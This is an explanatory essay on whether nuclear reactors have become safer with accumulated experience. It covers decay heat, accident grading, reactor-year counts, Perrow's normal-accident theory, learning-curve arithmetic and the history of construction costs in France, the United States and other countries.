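# Learning by doing and safety in nuclear power: the evidence from reactor generations

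## How reactors fail and how their safety is counted

Nuclear power plants generate electricity from the heat of splitting atoms. A reactor first supplied a public grid in 1954. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear body of the United Nations system, counted 417 power reactors in operation in July 2026 in its *Age Distribution* table. Between those dates, engineers built several generations of reactors, and the industry had three accidents that became known around the world.

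Many people expect a technology with as much history as nuclear power to have become safer through use, since people can learn from each failure. Economists use the term "learning by doing" for improvement that comes from building and operating a technology rather than from research, regulation or larger unit size. This effect is hard to test in nuclear power because the worst failures are so rare that a change in their rate is difficult to detect, and because people who argue about whether the rate has changed often mean different rates.

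### Heat after shutdown

A reactor makes heat by fission. A neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus and splits it into two lighter nuclei, releasing two or three more neutrons. Some of those neutrons split other nuclei, which sustains a chain reaction. The fragments fly apart, and their motion becomes heat in the surrounding fuel. In most reactors, water carries the heat away and makes the steam that drives a turbine. Operators control the reaction with rods that absorb neutrons. In a scram, a rapid shutdown that is usually automatic, all the rods go in together and the chain reaction stops within seconds.

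The heating does not stop with it. The fragments are radioactive, and their decay goes on warming the fuel for months. Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner published an approximation for this decay heat in 1948. In one common form, the share of the reactor's earlier power that remains is

P/P₀ ≈ 0.066 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

where t is the time since shutdown and T the time the reactor had been running, both in seconds. After a year of running, the share is about 6% one second after the scram, 1% after an hour, 0.5% after a day and a little over 0.1% after a month. But a large reactor produces around 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power. Half a percent of that is some 15 megawatts, enough to boil away roughly 450 tonnes of water a day, and no operator can switch it off.

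Most of the danger comes from the heat that the fuel keeps producing after the reactor shuts down. If the pumps stop or a large pipe breaks, the water around the fuel boils down and uncovers it. Steam cools much less well than water, so the fuel gets hotter. Above about 1,200 °C, the zirconium metal that encases the fuel reacts quickly with steam, giving off more heat as well as hydrogen, which can explode. The uranium dioxide fuel melts at around 2,800 °C, although some of it dissolves into the molten metal well before that. The mixture then slumps towards the bottom of the vessel. An accident in which some or all of the fuel overheats and melts is called a core melt. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, cooling failed about an hour after shutdown and three cores had largely melted within two or three days, according to *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, a reference page from the World Nuclear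 Association, the industry's trade body.

A reactor can also fail while the chain reaction is still running, if the power surges faster than the control rods can move. In most designs, the heat from a surge weakens the chain reaction. Hotter fuel makes the reaction less efficient, and steam bubbles in the water leave fewer neutrons slow enough to cause fission. Researchers in Idaho tested this in the 1950s and 1960s by running experimental reactors until they were destroyed, and the surges did limit themselves. In the Chernobyl design, steam strengthened the reaction instead.

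### The barriers

Three barriers separate the fuel from the open air. The innermost is the cladding, the sealed zirconium-alloy tubes that hold the ceramic fuel pellets. The pellets also trap most of the radioactive material, as long as they stay solid. The second barrier is a steel pressure vessel around the core, with walls up to 30 centimetres thick. The third, in a typical plant, is a containment building of reinforced concrete at least a metre thick. Operators monitor the cooling water for radioactivity, which indicates a cracked tube, and for water loss, which indicates a leak in the vessel or its pipes. They test the containment by raising the air pressure inside to about five times atmospheric and measuring how quickly the air escapes.

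A reactor's barriers do not fail independently, so multiplying their separate odds of failure understates the chance that all three fail together. If each barrier failed one time in a hundred, independent failures would coincide only one time in a million. But if decay heat is not removed, it will burst the cladding and can then melt through the vessel, while steam and hydrogen from the overheated core raise the pressure in the containment. Designers therefore put much of their effort into back-up cooling, with several pumps and power supplies of different kinds so that one fault does not disable them all.

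How well a containment holds the radioactive material from a melted core depends on its design. About half the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, but so little radioactivity escaped that months later people still assumed there had been no melt. At Fukushima, the World Nuclear Association acknowledges, large amounts of radioactive material escaped, first into the air and later into the cooling water. Fukushima showed that not every Western reactor would keep a melt inside the building, contrary to what the association's account of Three Mile Island had suggested.

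### Grading an accident

National authorities grade events on the seven-level International Nuclear Event Scale, which the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced in 1990. Levels 1 to 3 are an anomaly, an incident and a serious incident. Level 4 is an accident with local consequences, level 5 an accident with wider consequences, level 6 a serious accident and level 7 a major accident. The scale's designers intended each level to be about ten times as severe as the one below it. A grade depends on the radiation that reached people and the environment, the damage to barriers on the site, and the number of safeguards that failed, and it doesn't measure the likelihood of another event.

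Three accidents dominate the history:

- Three Mile Island, United States, 28 March 1979, level 5: one core partly melted and the containment held.
- Chernobyl, Soviet Ukraine, 26 April 1986, level 7: a power surge destroyed one reactor, and the explosion, the fire and radiation poisoning killed 30 people within three months.
- Fukushima Daiichi, Japan, 11 March 2011, level 7: a tsunami disabled the cooling and three cores melted.

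The Japanese authorities gave Fukushima a single severity rating, although three reactor cores melted. Anyone calculating an accident rate has to decide whether to count this as one accident or three.

### Reactor-years and the world fleet

Calculating an accident rate also requires a measure of total operating time. The usual unit is the reactor-year, which is one reactor in service for one year; ten reactors running for three years make 30 reactor-years. Core damage frequency is the expected number of severe fuel-damage accidents per reactor-year for a given plant or design. Engineers calculate it from the failure rates of components and the actions of operators, using a method called probabilistic risk assessment.

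Reactor-years do not account for a reactor's size. According to the European Nuclear Society's *Nuclear power plants, world-wide*, the Soviet plant at Obninsk, which joined the grid on 26 June 1954, had an output of 5 megawatts, and Britain's Calder Hall 1, which followed in August 1956, had 50. A year at either counts as much as a year at a modern 1,100-megawatt reactor.

The early fleet grew slowly, reaching 98 power reactors with a combined 685 reactor-years of experience by the end of 1970, according to the IAEA's 1971 article *operating experience with power reactors*. Construction boomed in the 1970s, when work began on an average of 25 to 30 units a year, and 253 plants were running in 1980, according to the IAEA officials Char and Csik, writing in 1987. By the end of 1990 there were 424, according to a notice headed *IAEA news*. Ten plants opened that year and twelve closed.

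Since then the fleet has hardly grown. The IAEA's *Nuclear Power Capacity Trend* shows 436 reactors at the end of 2010, 414 at the end of 2011 (the year of the Fukushima accident), and 413 at the end of 2023. New reactors, mostly in Asia, have roughly replaced the ones that closed.

Counts of the world's reactors in 2026 range from 411 to 443, mainly because organizations disagree about whether to include idle ones. The IAEA counts 417, excluding 21 that its *In Operation & Suspended Operation Reactors* lists as suspended, nearly all of them in Japan. The World Nuclear Association's *Reactor Database* gives 443 "operable" reactors, including suspended Japanese units, and lists three connected after the IAEA's July count. The annual World Nuclear Industry Status Report gives the lowest figure, 411, and puts 30 reactors in long-term outage. *Nuclear power's quarter-century of stagnation has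 no end in sight* (Green, 2026), a critic's summary of that report, also gives its figure for the historic peak, 438 reactors in 2002.

The latest IAEA total for accumulated operating experience, from 17 January 2026, is 20,551 reactor-years. With about 415 reactors running, it should be near 20,900 by the end of the year. Reactors now add as much experience every twenty months as they had accumulated up to 1970. But most of this new experience comes from old reactors. About half the reactors in the IAEA's age table are at least 40 years old, and only about one in eight is younger than ten. The industry can therefore have a large total but very little experience with its latest designs.

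### Four meanings of "safer"

The claim that nuclear power has become safer can refer to at least four quantities.

Core melts per reactor-year is the measure that most directly reflects the work of designers and operators. It also matters to owners, because a melt can leave a plant unusable even if no radioactive material escapes. People who live nearby have more reason to care about large releases per reactor-year, which depend on the containment as well as the core. A government choosing between nuclear power and coal needs to compare harm per unit of electricity, usually expressed as deaths per terawatt-hour (a billion kilowatt-hours). The public hears about accidents on the news, so it notices the total number per year worldwide, which rises as the fleet grows even if each reactor is as safe as before.

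Harm is the hardest of these to measure. Chernobyl killed 30 people in its first months, but in 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and the affected governments, projected up to about 4,000 eventual deaths among the people most exposed, more than a hundred times as many. The World Nuclear Association counts no deaths from radioactivity in the Fukushima accident. But Japanese authorities attribute more than 2,000 deaths in Fukushima Prefecture to the hardships of displacement after the disaster, and an analyst has to decide how many of those to attribute to the reactors.

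Even with perfect data, the four measures can move in different directions, as an example with two invented fleets shows. The early fleet has 100 reactors, each producing 4 terawatt-hours a year. A core melts once in 2,000 reactor-years, and one melt in ten causes a large release. The later fleet has 400 reactors, each producing 8 terawatt-hours a year. A core melts once in 4,000 reactor-years, but the containments are weaker, and one melt in four causes a large release. In this example, every large release kills 1,000 people and nothing else kills anyone.

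| Measure | Early fleet | Later fleet | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core melts per reactor-year | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 4,000 | Better |
| Large releases per reactor-year | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 16,000 | Worse |
| Deaths per terawatt-hour | 0.0125 | 0.0078 | Better |
| Core melts worldwide | One every 20 years | One every 10 years | Worse |

Deaths per terawatt-hour fall because each later reactor generates twice as much electricity as an early one. The early fleet averages 5 deaths a year and generates 400 terawatt-hours a year. The later fleet has a large release every 40 years on average, which works out to 25 deaths a year, but it generates 3,200 terawatt-hours a year. An advocate and a critic could both describe this history accurately and still disagree about whether the technology had become safer.

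The reactor fleet grew a little more than fourfold, from 98 units in 1970 to 417 in 2026. The accident rate per reactor-year would therefore have had to fall by more than three quarters to keep the expected number of accidents per year constant.

Reactor size may soon matter more than it has. Small modular reactors are units of up to 300 megawatts, and the IAEA's high projection for 2060 includes 284 gigawatts of them. That would mean 946 units of 300 megawatts or 1,136 of 250 (Hunt 2026, *IAEA's projections suggest there could be 1,000 SMRs by 2060*). The average reactor at the end of 2025 had a capacity of about 910 megawatts, so units of these sizes would need three to four reactor-years to generate what an average reactor generates in one. If their cores melted at the same rate per reactor-year, there would be three to four times as many melts for the same electricity. Each melt might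 do less damage, since a smaller core holds less radioactive material. Small units would also accumulate reactor-years much faster, which should help if reactors become safer through experience.

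## The argument that building more reactors makes them safer

People who expect reactors to improve with use usually reason from other machines. In *Nothing Is More Dangerous Than Sacrificing Progress To Safety*, Hendershott and Watkins compare them to cars and aircraft. They write that a car of the 1950s or 1960s typically lasted less than 100,000 miles, while someone buying a Toyota in 2022 could reasonably expect 300,000 miles without a breakdown. They credit "ingenuity and learning" for the improvement. They think nuclear power missed out on both because critics blocked new designs in the name of safety, and they argue that "you end up unsafe because you are not innovating."

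*Why Nuclear Energy Isn't Getting Safer*, a 2010s magazine article from How We Get To Next, reaches a similar conclusion by starting from the lack of new reactors. It argues that public opposition stops companies from building newer designs, so owners keep old plants running past their intended lifetimes, and upgrades can improve those plants only so far.

Both articles skip steps. In full, the argument needs five premises:

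1. Operating reactors produces failures and near failures.
2. Operators report these events, and engineers work out why they happened.
3. The lessons reach other plants and later designs.
4. The gains outrun the new hazards that come with larger units, new designs, new operators and ageing equipment.
5. The improvement is large enough to observe.

Reactors could become safer without anyone being able to show it, but a government that builds more of them because it expects this to make them safer needs to be able to check that it has.

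### Learning from aircraft and from reactors

Officials as well as enthusiasts often compare nuclear power with aviation. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) describes a manager in Chinese infrastructure who told an expert forum that the practices that make air travel safe would also work for reactors. Downer thinks those practices mostly cannot work for reactors.

Formally, regulators assess reactors and airliners in the same way. They test the components, then calculate how often the whole system should fail. Testing alone cannot establish the reliability they want. A critical aircraft system must average a billion hours between failures, and a single test unit would have to run for 114,000 years to demonstrate that. The calculations depend on assumptions about how components interact, any of which could be wrong, but the predictions for airliners have usually been correct.

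Downer's explanation is that aviation regulators rely in practice on the service record of earlier, very similar aircraft. Airlines fly thousands of near-identical jets almost around the clock, which exposes rare faults. Investigators work hard to explain each failure. Manufacturers then change the faulty detail and leave nearly everything else alone, so that old lessons still apply to new aircraft. After two De Havilland Comets broke up in 1953 and 1954, investigators traced the cracks to the corners of the rectangular windows, a weakness that pressure tests had not revealed. Airliners have had rounded windows ever since.

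This account undercuts Hendershott and Watkins's use of the aviation example. They blame nuclear power's troubles on unchanging designs, but airliners became safe partly because manufacturers changed their designs very little. Manufacturers waited until air forces had used electronic flight controls and composite materials for decades before putting either into airliners. Concorde was the exception. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights in 27 years. Concorde had no fatal crash in its first 24 years and looked very safe, but a single crash in 2000 made its record, by Downer's reckoning, ten times worse than that of conventional jets.

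The world's reactor fleet is more like Concorde's than the Boeing 737's. It has some 400 reactors of several types, each with several generations, and builders adapt each plant to local conditions such as earthquake and flood risk. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts stressed that the wrecked reactors had little in common with plants elsewhere. Downer points out that this defence also weakens the safety case for those other plants, because if an accident at a different design is irrelevant to a given reactor, so are the years in which different designs ran safely.

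The contrast is a matter of degree. Most of the world's reactors are pressurized-water units, and many plants share similar pumps, valves and fuel. Downer accepts that some lessons apply to other reactors, and that after Fukushima designers are unlikely to put all of a new plant's backup generators underground. But such a general lesson is much less useful than knowing how a particular rivet pattern cracks in salty air.

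Severe reactor accidents are also too rare to provide steady feedback, whereas a carmaker can study thousands of failures and correct the next model. In the 1970s the physicist Alvin Weinberg, a former director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, used a calculated risk of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years in *Outline for An Acceptable Nuclear Future*. The figure came from a government-sponsored study of American reactors. At that rate, today's 417 reactors would have a meltdown about once every 48 years. Engineers who changed a design after one meltdown would probably retire before the next one showed whether the change had worked.

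A meltdown weakens the feedback further because it can stop the construction that the industry is supposed to learn from. Nikolaus Muellner, head of the International Nuclear Risk Assessment Group, told How We Get To Next that construction of new plants declined between 1990 and 2010. Chernobyl contributed to that decline, so designers had fewer new plants where they could apply its lessons.

Reactor operators do seem to learn when they get daily feedback, as they do on whether the plant is running. Zio, Shirvan and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear power technology*, observe that only reactor types with a lot of prior experience achieve high capacity factors, meaning they deliver most of the electricity they could in theory produce. China's HTR-PM, a high-temperature gas reactor, had a capacity factor of about 1% in its first two years on the grid. Operators get no comparable daily measure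 of how close a plant is to a meltdown.

Some advocates would change the technology to fit the aviation model. The Breakthrough Institute's *Wide-Body Aircraft* notes that aircraft makers must build thousands of units before learning on the assembly line repays their investment, and concludes that reactors must become much smaller. Devanney wants regulators to copy aviation's pass-or-fail tests of full-scale prototypes. Both ideas would produce more evidence before an accident. But prototype tests catch only the faults that testers think to provoke. The Comet's makers tested its cabin under pressure, and it still failed in flight.

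### Perrow's normal accidents

An industry that learned from every failure might still not get safer if growth and added safeguards created new ways to fail. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed this objection after writing a paper on Three Mile Island in 1979. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some accidents are built into certain systems, however hard people try to prevent them.

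Perrow's theory, which he later summarized in the encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, concerns systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, processes run fast and in a fixed order with little slack, so one failure spreads before anyone can step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since another teacher can cover for an absent one, while a dam is tightly coupled but simple. Perrow classed nuclear plants as both complex and tightly coupled.

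Three Mile Island was his model case. He counted four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was a fault in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone, but together the failures produced instrument readings that were accurate yet misleading. The operators followed their training and cut back the emergency water supply, which made matters worse.

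If Perrow is right, engineers cannot add a safeguard after each failure and expect the risk to keep falling, because every alarm, valve and back-up pump is another part that can interact with the rest. At Chernobyl, the fatal power surge came during a test of a new safety system. Perrow also objected to the size of American reactors, which companies had enlarged from a small navy design to make cheaper electricity. He considered the larger size unsafe. He also saw a conflict in running such a plant between the central control needed for fast-moving failures and the freedom to improvise that people on the spot need when a failure is unforeseen.

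Perrow concluded that society should abandon, shrink or redesign systems of this kind if they could also cause a catastrophe. Looking back in The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents*, he wrote of such a system that "perhaps it should not exist."

The theory leaves more room for learning than that conclusion implies. Perrow distinguished these "system accidents" from the far more common accidents in which a component fails or somebody makes a serious mistake. He thought people could prevent the common kind, and he counted Chernobyl among them. He also acknowledged that most systems that began as complex and tightly coupled had since become simpler or more loosely coupled, and that nuclear plants might become highly reliable "in time". But he doubted that organizations would learn from accidents. He argued that investigators tend to blame operators because retraining a few people costs less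 than redesigning a plant. They also look for faults at the plant that had the accident, and rarely check how many other plants have the same faults but have had no accident.

A rival group of researchers, including Karlene Roberts, Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini, developed high-reliability theory. They argued that an organization can run a hazardous technology almost without failure if it trains constantly, learns from experience and makes safety a goal at every level. In 1993, the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using accidents and near misses involving American nuclear weapons. He found that high-reliability theory explained them poorly. Military units had their own interests to protect, and often learned nothing or drew the wrong lesson.

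Sagan's result is a warning for civilian nuclear power but weak evidence about it, because weapons commands work in secret, whereas most power companies answer to an outside regulator and have to report their faults. The two theories are also hard to test against each other, because Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable but rare is compatible with almost any period without one. Neither theory includes an estimate of how far experience can reduce the risk.

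### Wright's curve

The usual way to put a figure on learning comes from aircraft manufacturing. In 1936 Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the Curtiss-Wright Corporation, plotted the cost of airplanes against their place in the production sequence. On logarithmic scales the points fell close to a straight line, which corresponds to the formula

C(N) = C₁ × N^(−b)

where C₁ is the cost of the first airplane, C(N) the cost of the Nth, and b a constant that measures how steeply cost falls. Each doubling of N multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), whether production goes from 10 to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. The learning rate, as *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) defines it, is the share of the cost that each doubling removes:

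learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

Wright had little data. According to Mishina, in *Learning by New Experiences*, one of Wright's data series ended before 150 airplanes and another before 40. *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* notes that Wright's hypothesis concerned the average labour cost of all the airplanes built so far. Later writers often apply the formula to the latest unit instead, which gives the same value of b over a long production run.

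Wartime production supplied much longer series. Mishina studied Boeing's Seattle plant, where the direct labour needed to build each B-17 bomber airframe fell from 142,837 hours in September 1941 to 15,316 in August 1944. Fitting Wright's formula to the monthly figures gives b = 0.472, a learning rate of 27.9%.

The same formula can describe an accident rate. Let N be the world's accumulated reactor-years and λ(N) the number of accidents per reactor-year:

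λ(N) = λ₁ × N^(−b)

This is an assumption, since Wright's data were not about accidents. But it makes it possible to calculate how fast reactors would have to improve for a larger fleet to have fewer accidents.

### When reactors get safer and accidents increase

Accidents per year equal the number of reactors multiplied by the accident rate. Suppose that the fleet grows by a steady percentage each year. Accumulated experience then grows in proportion to the fleet, so the number of reactors is some constant times N, and

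accidents per year ∝ N × N^(−b) = N^(1−b)

This quantity rises with N whenever b is less than 1. At b = 1 the learning rate is 50%, so the accident rate must at least halve with every doubling of experience to keep yearly accidents from rising.

At a learning rate of 20%, which would be respectable in manufacturing, b is about 0.32. A tenfold expansion would then reduce the accident rate per reactor to 10^(−0.32), or about 0.48, of its old value. With ten times as many reactors, the world would have nearly five times as many accidents a year.

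| Learning rate | b | Accident rate after tenfold growth | Accidents per year after tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | unchanged | 10 times |
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.70 of the old rate | 7.0 times |
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.48 of the old rate | 4.8 times |
| 30% | 0.51 | 0.31 of the old rate | 3.1 times |
| 50% | 1 | 0.10 of the old rate | unchanged |

The actual fleet has needed a lower learning rate to keep yearly accidents from rising, because it stopped growing while its experience kept accumulating. Since 1970, the fleet has grown fourfold and accumulated reactor-years have grown thirtyfold. Over that period, a learning rate of about 26% would have kept yearly accidents constant, and a rate of 20% would have let them rise by some 40%. In a fleet of constant size, any learning reduces the yearly total. The 50% requirement applies to the rapid, sustained expansion that advocates of new reactors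 want.

Perrow's theory would make the requirement harder to meet. If some accidents come from the structure of the system and do not decline with experience, learning can reduce only the rest of the accident rate. Suppose that half the original rate is fixed and the other half falls with a 20% learning rate. Tenfold growth then leaves the overall rate at 74% of its old value, and yearly accidents rise more than sevenfold.

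Weinberg saw the conflict between the two measures while planning for a world with thousands of breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they consume. A risk of one meltdown in 20,000 years might satisfy a company with one reactor, but at the same risk per reactor, a world with 10,000 reactors would have a meltdown every two years. He doubted the industry would survive this, and compared reactors to aircraft, which regulators ground by type when too many have trouble. The official American target for breeders was one meltdown per million reactor-years, or one a century for the same 10,000 reactors.

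Experience alone is unlikely to cut the rate fiftyfold, from one in 20,000 to one in a million. At a 20% learning rate, that would take between 17 and 18 doublings of experience, or about 190,000 times the starting amount. Weinberg expected the technology to evolve, but he also proposed remote sites, tighter security and a more professional workforce. In *The future of nuclear energy*, Weinberg (1981) still made a further cut in the probability of serious accidents a condition of any major nuclear programme.

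Aviation shows that an industry can grow without a matching growth in accidents. American airlines and their counterparts had 51 fatal crashes in 1929, about one per million miles flown, according to *Book Review*, Downer's review of Carl Macrae's study of airline safety. At that rate, today's traffic would produce more than 7,000 a year, which implies that traffic has grown about 140-fold. The actual number of crashes is far lower. Airlines achieved this with the frequent feedback and stable designs that nuclear power lacks.

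### Was it the building that helped?

If the accident rate per reactor-year did fall, building and running reactors might not be the reason. Research could have produced better designs, regulators could have imposed better rules, or unit sizes could have changed. Owners could also have closed their worst plants. In a hypothetical fleet of 100 reactors, where ten have a meltdown risk of 1 in 500 a year and ninety have a risk of 1 in 5,000, the average risk is about 1 in 2,600. Closing the ten riskier plants would lower the average to 1 in 5,000, even if nobody had learned to run a reactor more safely.

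Economists have had the same trouble with costs. Thompson (2012) points out in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve. Besides more proficient workers, Wright mentioned better tooling and spreading set-up time over more airplanes, and a factory can get both just by producing at high volume. Mishina notes that total output to date and current output usually rise together, which makes it very hard to separate the effects of experience from those of scale.

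Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, describe two further problems that also apply to safety. The first is reverse causation. A cheap product sells more, and similarly a country whose reactors run well is likely to build more of them, while one that has an accident may stop. The second is that experience is hard to distinguish from the passage of time, during which materials, computers and institutions improve anyway. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) explains that adding up production over many years smooths out fluctuations, so the total tends to follow a steady trend. This problem is severe for reactors because a fleet of nearly constant size adds about the same amount of experience each year, so a graph of accidents against experience looks much like a graph of accidents against the date.

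Lafond and colleagues avoided this problem by studying American production in the Second World War. Military need drove demand, and output rose sharply and then collapsed, which separated experience from time. Using data on ships, aircraft, vehicles and more than 500 other military products, they attributed about half the fall in costs to experience and half to a general trend over time. Results varied widely between products. At Ford, the labour needed for each armoured car kept falling after monthly output had dropped, which suggests that experience rather than scale was responsible. At Boeing, by contrast, Mishina found that productivity stopped improving once production slowed.

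Nuclear power has had no natural experiment as clean as the war. Comparing groups of plants could still help distinguish between the explanations, because each implies a different pattern.

| Possible cause of improvement | Pattern to look for |
|---|---|
| Learning by doing | Among plants of the same design and age, those with more experienced operators do better |
| Regulation | Performance improves soon after a new rule, but only at the plants that have to follow it |
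| Research | New designs do better from their first year, even with little earlier operation of similar plants |
| Unit size | Large and small reactors of the same type and era differ |
| Closure of bad plants | The fleet average improves while each surviving plant stays the same |

Meltdowns are too rare for most of these comparisons, so analysts use larger sets of less serious events, and the results depend on which events they include. Rose and Sweeting (2016) found little or no learning, depending on the database. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) found a decline in the rate of events, with an abrupt change around Chernobyl.

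It is difficult to say whether an abrupt change after an accident counts as learning by doing. Regulators may have imposed the improvements, but they acted on what they had learned from operating experience. For a government deciding whether to build another hundred reactors, the relevant comparison is with a smaller fleet. If the accident and the inquiry would have led to the same rules with half as many reactors, the extra reactors did not make the others safer.

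## What happened to costs as more reactors were built

In most countries, later reactors cost more to build than earlier ones, even after correction for inflation, although learning by doing should lower costs. Any such effect should be easier to see in construction costs than in the accident record, because meltdowns are rare and researchers have cost figures for several hundred reactors.

Researchers usually compare overnight costs, which leave out interest, as if the plant were built in one night. They divide this cost by the plant's capacity to get a cost per kilowatt, so they can compare reactors of different sizes.

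### The French programme

France had nearly ideal conditions for learning. Between the early 1970s and 2000, a single state-owned utility, Électricité de France (EDF), built 58 pressurized-water reactors and managed the construction itself. The early reactors followed a design licensed from the American company Westinghouse, and EDF ordered them in long series. Marcel Boiteux, who headed the utility, recalled that the rule was "right now, we change nothing," and that managers filed engineers' clever ideas for the next series.

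The costs stayed confidential until around 2000, when official reports disclosed the programme's yearly spending. Grubler (2009), in *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*, used these totals to estimate what reactors cost at different dates. He knew when work on each reactor had started and finished, and he assumed that spending on each one rose to a peak and then fell. From this he estimated how much capacity EDF had built each year, and he divided that year's spending by it.

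In 1998 francs, the cost per kilowatt rose from about 4,200 in 1974 to about 7,000 in 1984 and 10,000 in 1990. For the last four reactors it was about 14,500, roughly 3.5 times the 1974 figure. Under other assumptions about when the money was spent, the cost rose by a factor of between 3 and 4.2. Average construction time doubled, from 63 months for the first six reactors to 126 for the last four.

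Grubler blamed EDF for abandoning its policy. The utility moved from 900-megawatt reactors to 1,300-megawatt ones, replaced Westinghouse features with French ones, and finished with the N4, a new French design of about 1,500 megawatts. Orders also slowed after 1981 because France needed less electricity than planners had forecast, and the industry stretched out the remaining work to keep its staff. The new designs were safer, but Grubler thought safety explained little of the increase, because the changes were mainly meant to increase output, French content and exports.

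In 2012 the French Court of Auditors published construction costs for each pair of reactors. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) found that Grubler's estimates were accurate for the early reactors but too high for the late ones. In 2010 euros, the first pair, at Fessenheim, cost €836 per kilowatt and the last, at Civaux, cost €1,251, only about 1.5 times as much.

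That comparison depends heavily on which pair is chosen as the last. The other two N4 reactors, at Chooz, cost €1,635 per kilowatt, nearly twice as much as Fessenheim. The auditors' figures for individual pairs also left out some engineering and start-up costs. *Nuclear reactors' construction costs* (Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, 2013) used fuller data from EDF and found a rise from €920 per kilowatt for a pair finished in 1980 to €2,200 for Chooz. A factor of a little over 2 is therefore a better estimate of the French increase than 1.5 or 3.5.

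### What repetition saved in France

Costs could have risen across the whole programme even if builders got better at each design. To check, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque related the cost of 29 pairs of reactors to their size, construction time and reliability, and to the number of reactors EDF had already completed. They counted the completed reactors in three ways: all of them, those of the same size class, and those of exactly the same type.

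Each reactor completed in the programme, whatever its size or type, was associated with a cost about 1.2% higher for the next one. If the two were in the same size class, this increase was offset by a 0.5% reduction, and if they were also of the same type, by a further 0.6%. By these estimates, repeating a design kept the cost roughly level, because the three effects almost cancelled, while changing the design made the next reactor more expensive.

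The estimates are fragile because French reactors became larger and slower to build as EDF gained experience. An ordinary regression could not separate the effects of size, construction time and experience on cost, so Escobar Rangel and Lévêque got clear results only after merging the overlapping variables into a few composite ones.

Their cost table suggests that much of the saving came early in a series. At Paluel, the second pair of 1,300-megawatt reactors cost 24% less than the first, and Civaux cost nearly a quarter less than Chooz. But the next two pairs of the Paluel type cost about as much as Paluel's second pair, or more, and the cost of the 900-megawatt reactors did not fall steadily. Sorting out the problems of a new design seems to have produced one substantial saving and little improvement after that.

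Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel looked for the same effect in combined French and American data. They distinguished reactors by model and by architect-engineer, the firm that supervises the design and coordinates the contractors. Construction costs fell only when the same firm had built the same model before. They reported a saving of 12.4% on the second unit, based on an estimated elasticity of 0.124, though in Wright's formula that elasticity would mean a learning rate of about 8%. A firm's experience with other models brought no significant saving and was associated with longer construction times.

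These results support standardisation, but this means keeping the same firm as well as the same design. A country gains little by building many reactors if it keeps changing either one.

### Learning rates in seven countries

Early research on costs focused mostly on France and the United States. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, covered 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those built. They found that costs rose much less outside the United States, and fell in some countries and periods. They concluded that rising costs are not inherent to nuclear technology.

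South Korea, where costs fell continuously, was their best example. Two of the three worked at the Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear think tank. Its summary, *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, points out that South Korea began by importing large foreign reactors and so skipped the demonstration stage. A single Korean utility also designs, builds, owns and operates the plants.

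*Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang, 2017) calculates learning rates from the same data, measuring experience by the total capacity on which construction had started. Costs fell at first, then began to rise in the late 1960s in the United States and a few years later elsewhere, so Lang fitted separate lines to the periods before and after the change. A negative learning rate means that costs rose as experience grew.

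| Country | Before the turn, by world capacity | After the turn, by world capacity | After the turn, by the country's own capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 23% | −94% | −102% |
| Canada | 27% | −23% | −20% |
| France | 34% | −28% | −10% |
| West Germany | 28% | −82% | −62% |
| Japan | 35% | −56% | −35% |
| India | 7% | −54% | −8% |
| South Korea | no reactors yet | 33% | 12% |

A learning rate of −94% means that American costs nearly doubled with each doubling of world capacity. South Korea's rate is 33% when measured against world capacity and 12% when measured against its own. World capacity doubled only about 2.3 times in the later period, so even a modest fall in Korean costs works out to a large fall per doubling. South Korea's own capacity started from nothing and doubled many more times. If Korean builders learned mainly from Korean projects, 12% is the better figure.

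A single rate also doesn't show whether the cost trend changed during the period. Later research on Japan found that costs were stable between 1980 and 2011, which suggests that most of the cost increase reflected in Lang's −56% rate came in the 1970s.

Lang calculated that if costs had kept falling at the early American rate, an American reactor would have cost $349 per kilowatt in 2015 instead of $3,881, assuming the world started only as many reactors as it actually did. He estimated that with faster construction as well, nuclear power could have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths, mostly from coal pollution.

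The projection extends a line fitted to reactors of the 1950s and 1960s across another four doublings. It also treats the early fall in cost as learning, although reactors grew in those years from tens of megawatts to several hundred. A large reactor can be cheaper per kilowatt than a small prototype even if nobody learned anything from the prototype.

### The dispute over the data

In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) criticized Lovering and colleagues, arguing that demonstration reactors provide little evidence about the cost of 1,000-megawatt plants built after 1970. They had similar doubts about the American reactors of 1964 to 1967, which utilities bought as finished plants from manufacturers under "turnkey" contracts.

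They also objected to the use of overnight cost, which leaves out the interest investors pay during the years of construction. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) reported in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* that interest made up about 35% of the total cost of American plants begun in the mid-1960s and 65% for those begun a decade later. With those shares, if two plants had the same overnight cost, the later one would cost almost twice as much in total.

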